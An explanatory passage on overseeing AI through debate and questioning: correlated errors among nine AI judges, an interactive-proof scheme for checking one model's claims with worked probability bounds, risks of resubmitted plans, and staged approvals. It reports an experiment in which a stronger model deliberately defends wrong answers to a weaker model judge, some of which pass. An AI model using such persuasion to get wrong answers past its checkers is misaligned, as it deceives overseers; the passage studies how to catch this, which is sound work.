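Unanimity among AI judges can be misleading too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. People also disagreed on many of the items, and neither study involved debates, so the exact figures may not carry over.

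The director could also decline to decide when unsure, but this doesn't catch confident mistakes like those people made after reading the technology debates. Delay can do harm too, for example if the plan is to test a treatment for patients who have no other option.

### Questioning one model

People more often see a single model's answer than a debate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses when a person is justified in accepting such an answer after asking the model for details and checking them. The person rejects the answer if any check fails or if time runs out before enough checks have passed.

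The claim must be definitely true or false and can't change during the review. Each check that counts as evidence must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. The person must also carry out the checks with known reliability and have time to do enough of them. For true claims to usually pass, the model must also answer adequately.

One of their examples is a conference schedule. A model claims that it has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the organiser does it correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

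1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99. With *c* at 0.9, the bound is 0.991 per check. A bad schedule could still have an 83% chance of passing 20 checks, and it takes 332 checks to bring that below 5%. An organiser is unlikely to do that many, and even less likely to do them all without a mistake.

An opponent could make this much easier. If Bob notices that Lee is scheduled for a keynote at 10:00 and a panel that starts before the keynote ends, he can name the two sessions, and the organiser only has to compare their times. This only works if Bob finds the clash, and a short computer program would check a timetable better than either of them.

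Zhang and colleagues tested their idea only with models in both roles, and without the acceptance rule in their proofs. On graduate science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the wrong answers that a stronger model deliberately defended, and 9% when that model was told its questioner was weaker. On a harder exam, where the stronger model answered normally, Haiku accepted 32% of the stronger model's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do the checks reliably enough.

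The guarantee doesn't cover contested judgements or repeated reviews of a revised proposal. The second limit matters for approvals because people usually revise a rejected plan and resubmit it. If each version of a dangerous plan has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. A director who uses debate should therefore keep count of the rejected versions.

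### Making the decision smaller

Before deciding on a release, the director may be able to approve a study of the insects in a sealed greenhouse, where the laboratory could destroy them if something went wrong. A won debate could reasonably support that step if the director had good reason to think the greenhouse would contain the insects and someone was watching for problems. Approving the release would require evidence that didn't depend on the same judge, such as measurements from the greenhouse and a review by independent experts.

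Christiano points out a limit of this approach, which is that things can get worse over a thousand steps that people don't understand, even if every decision is small and every change slow. A director who approves each step separately would also have to review the steps' combined effect.
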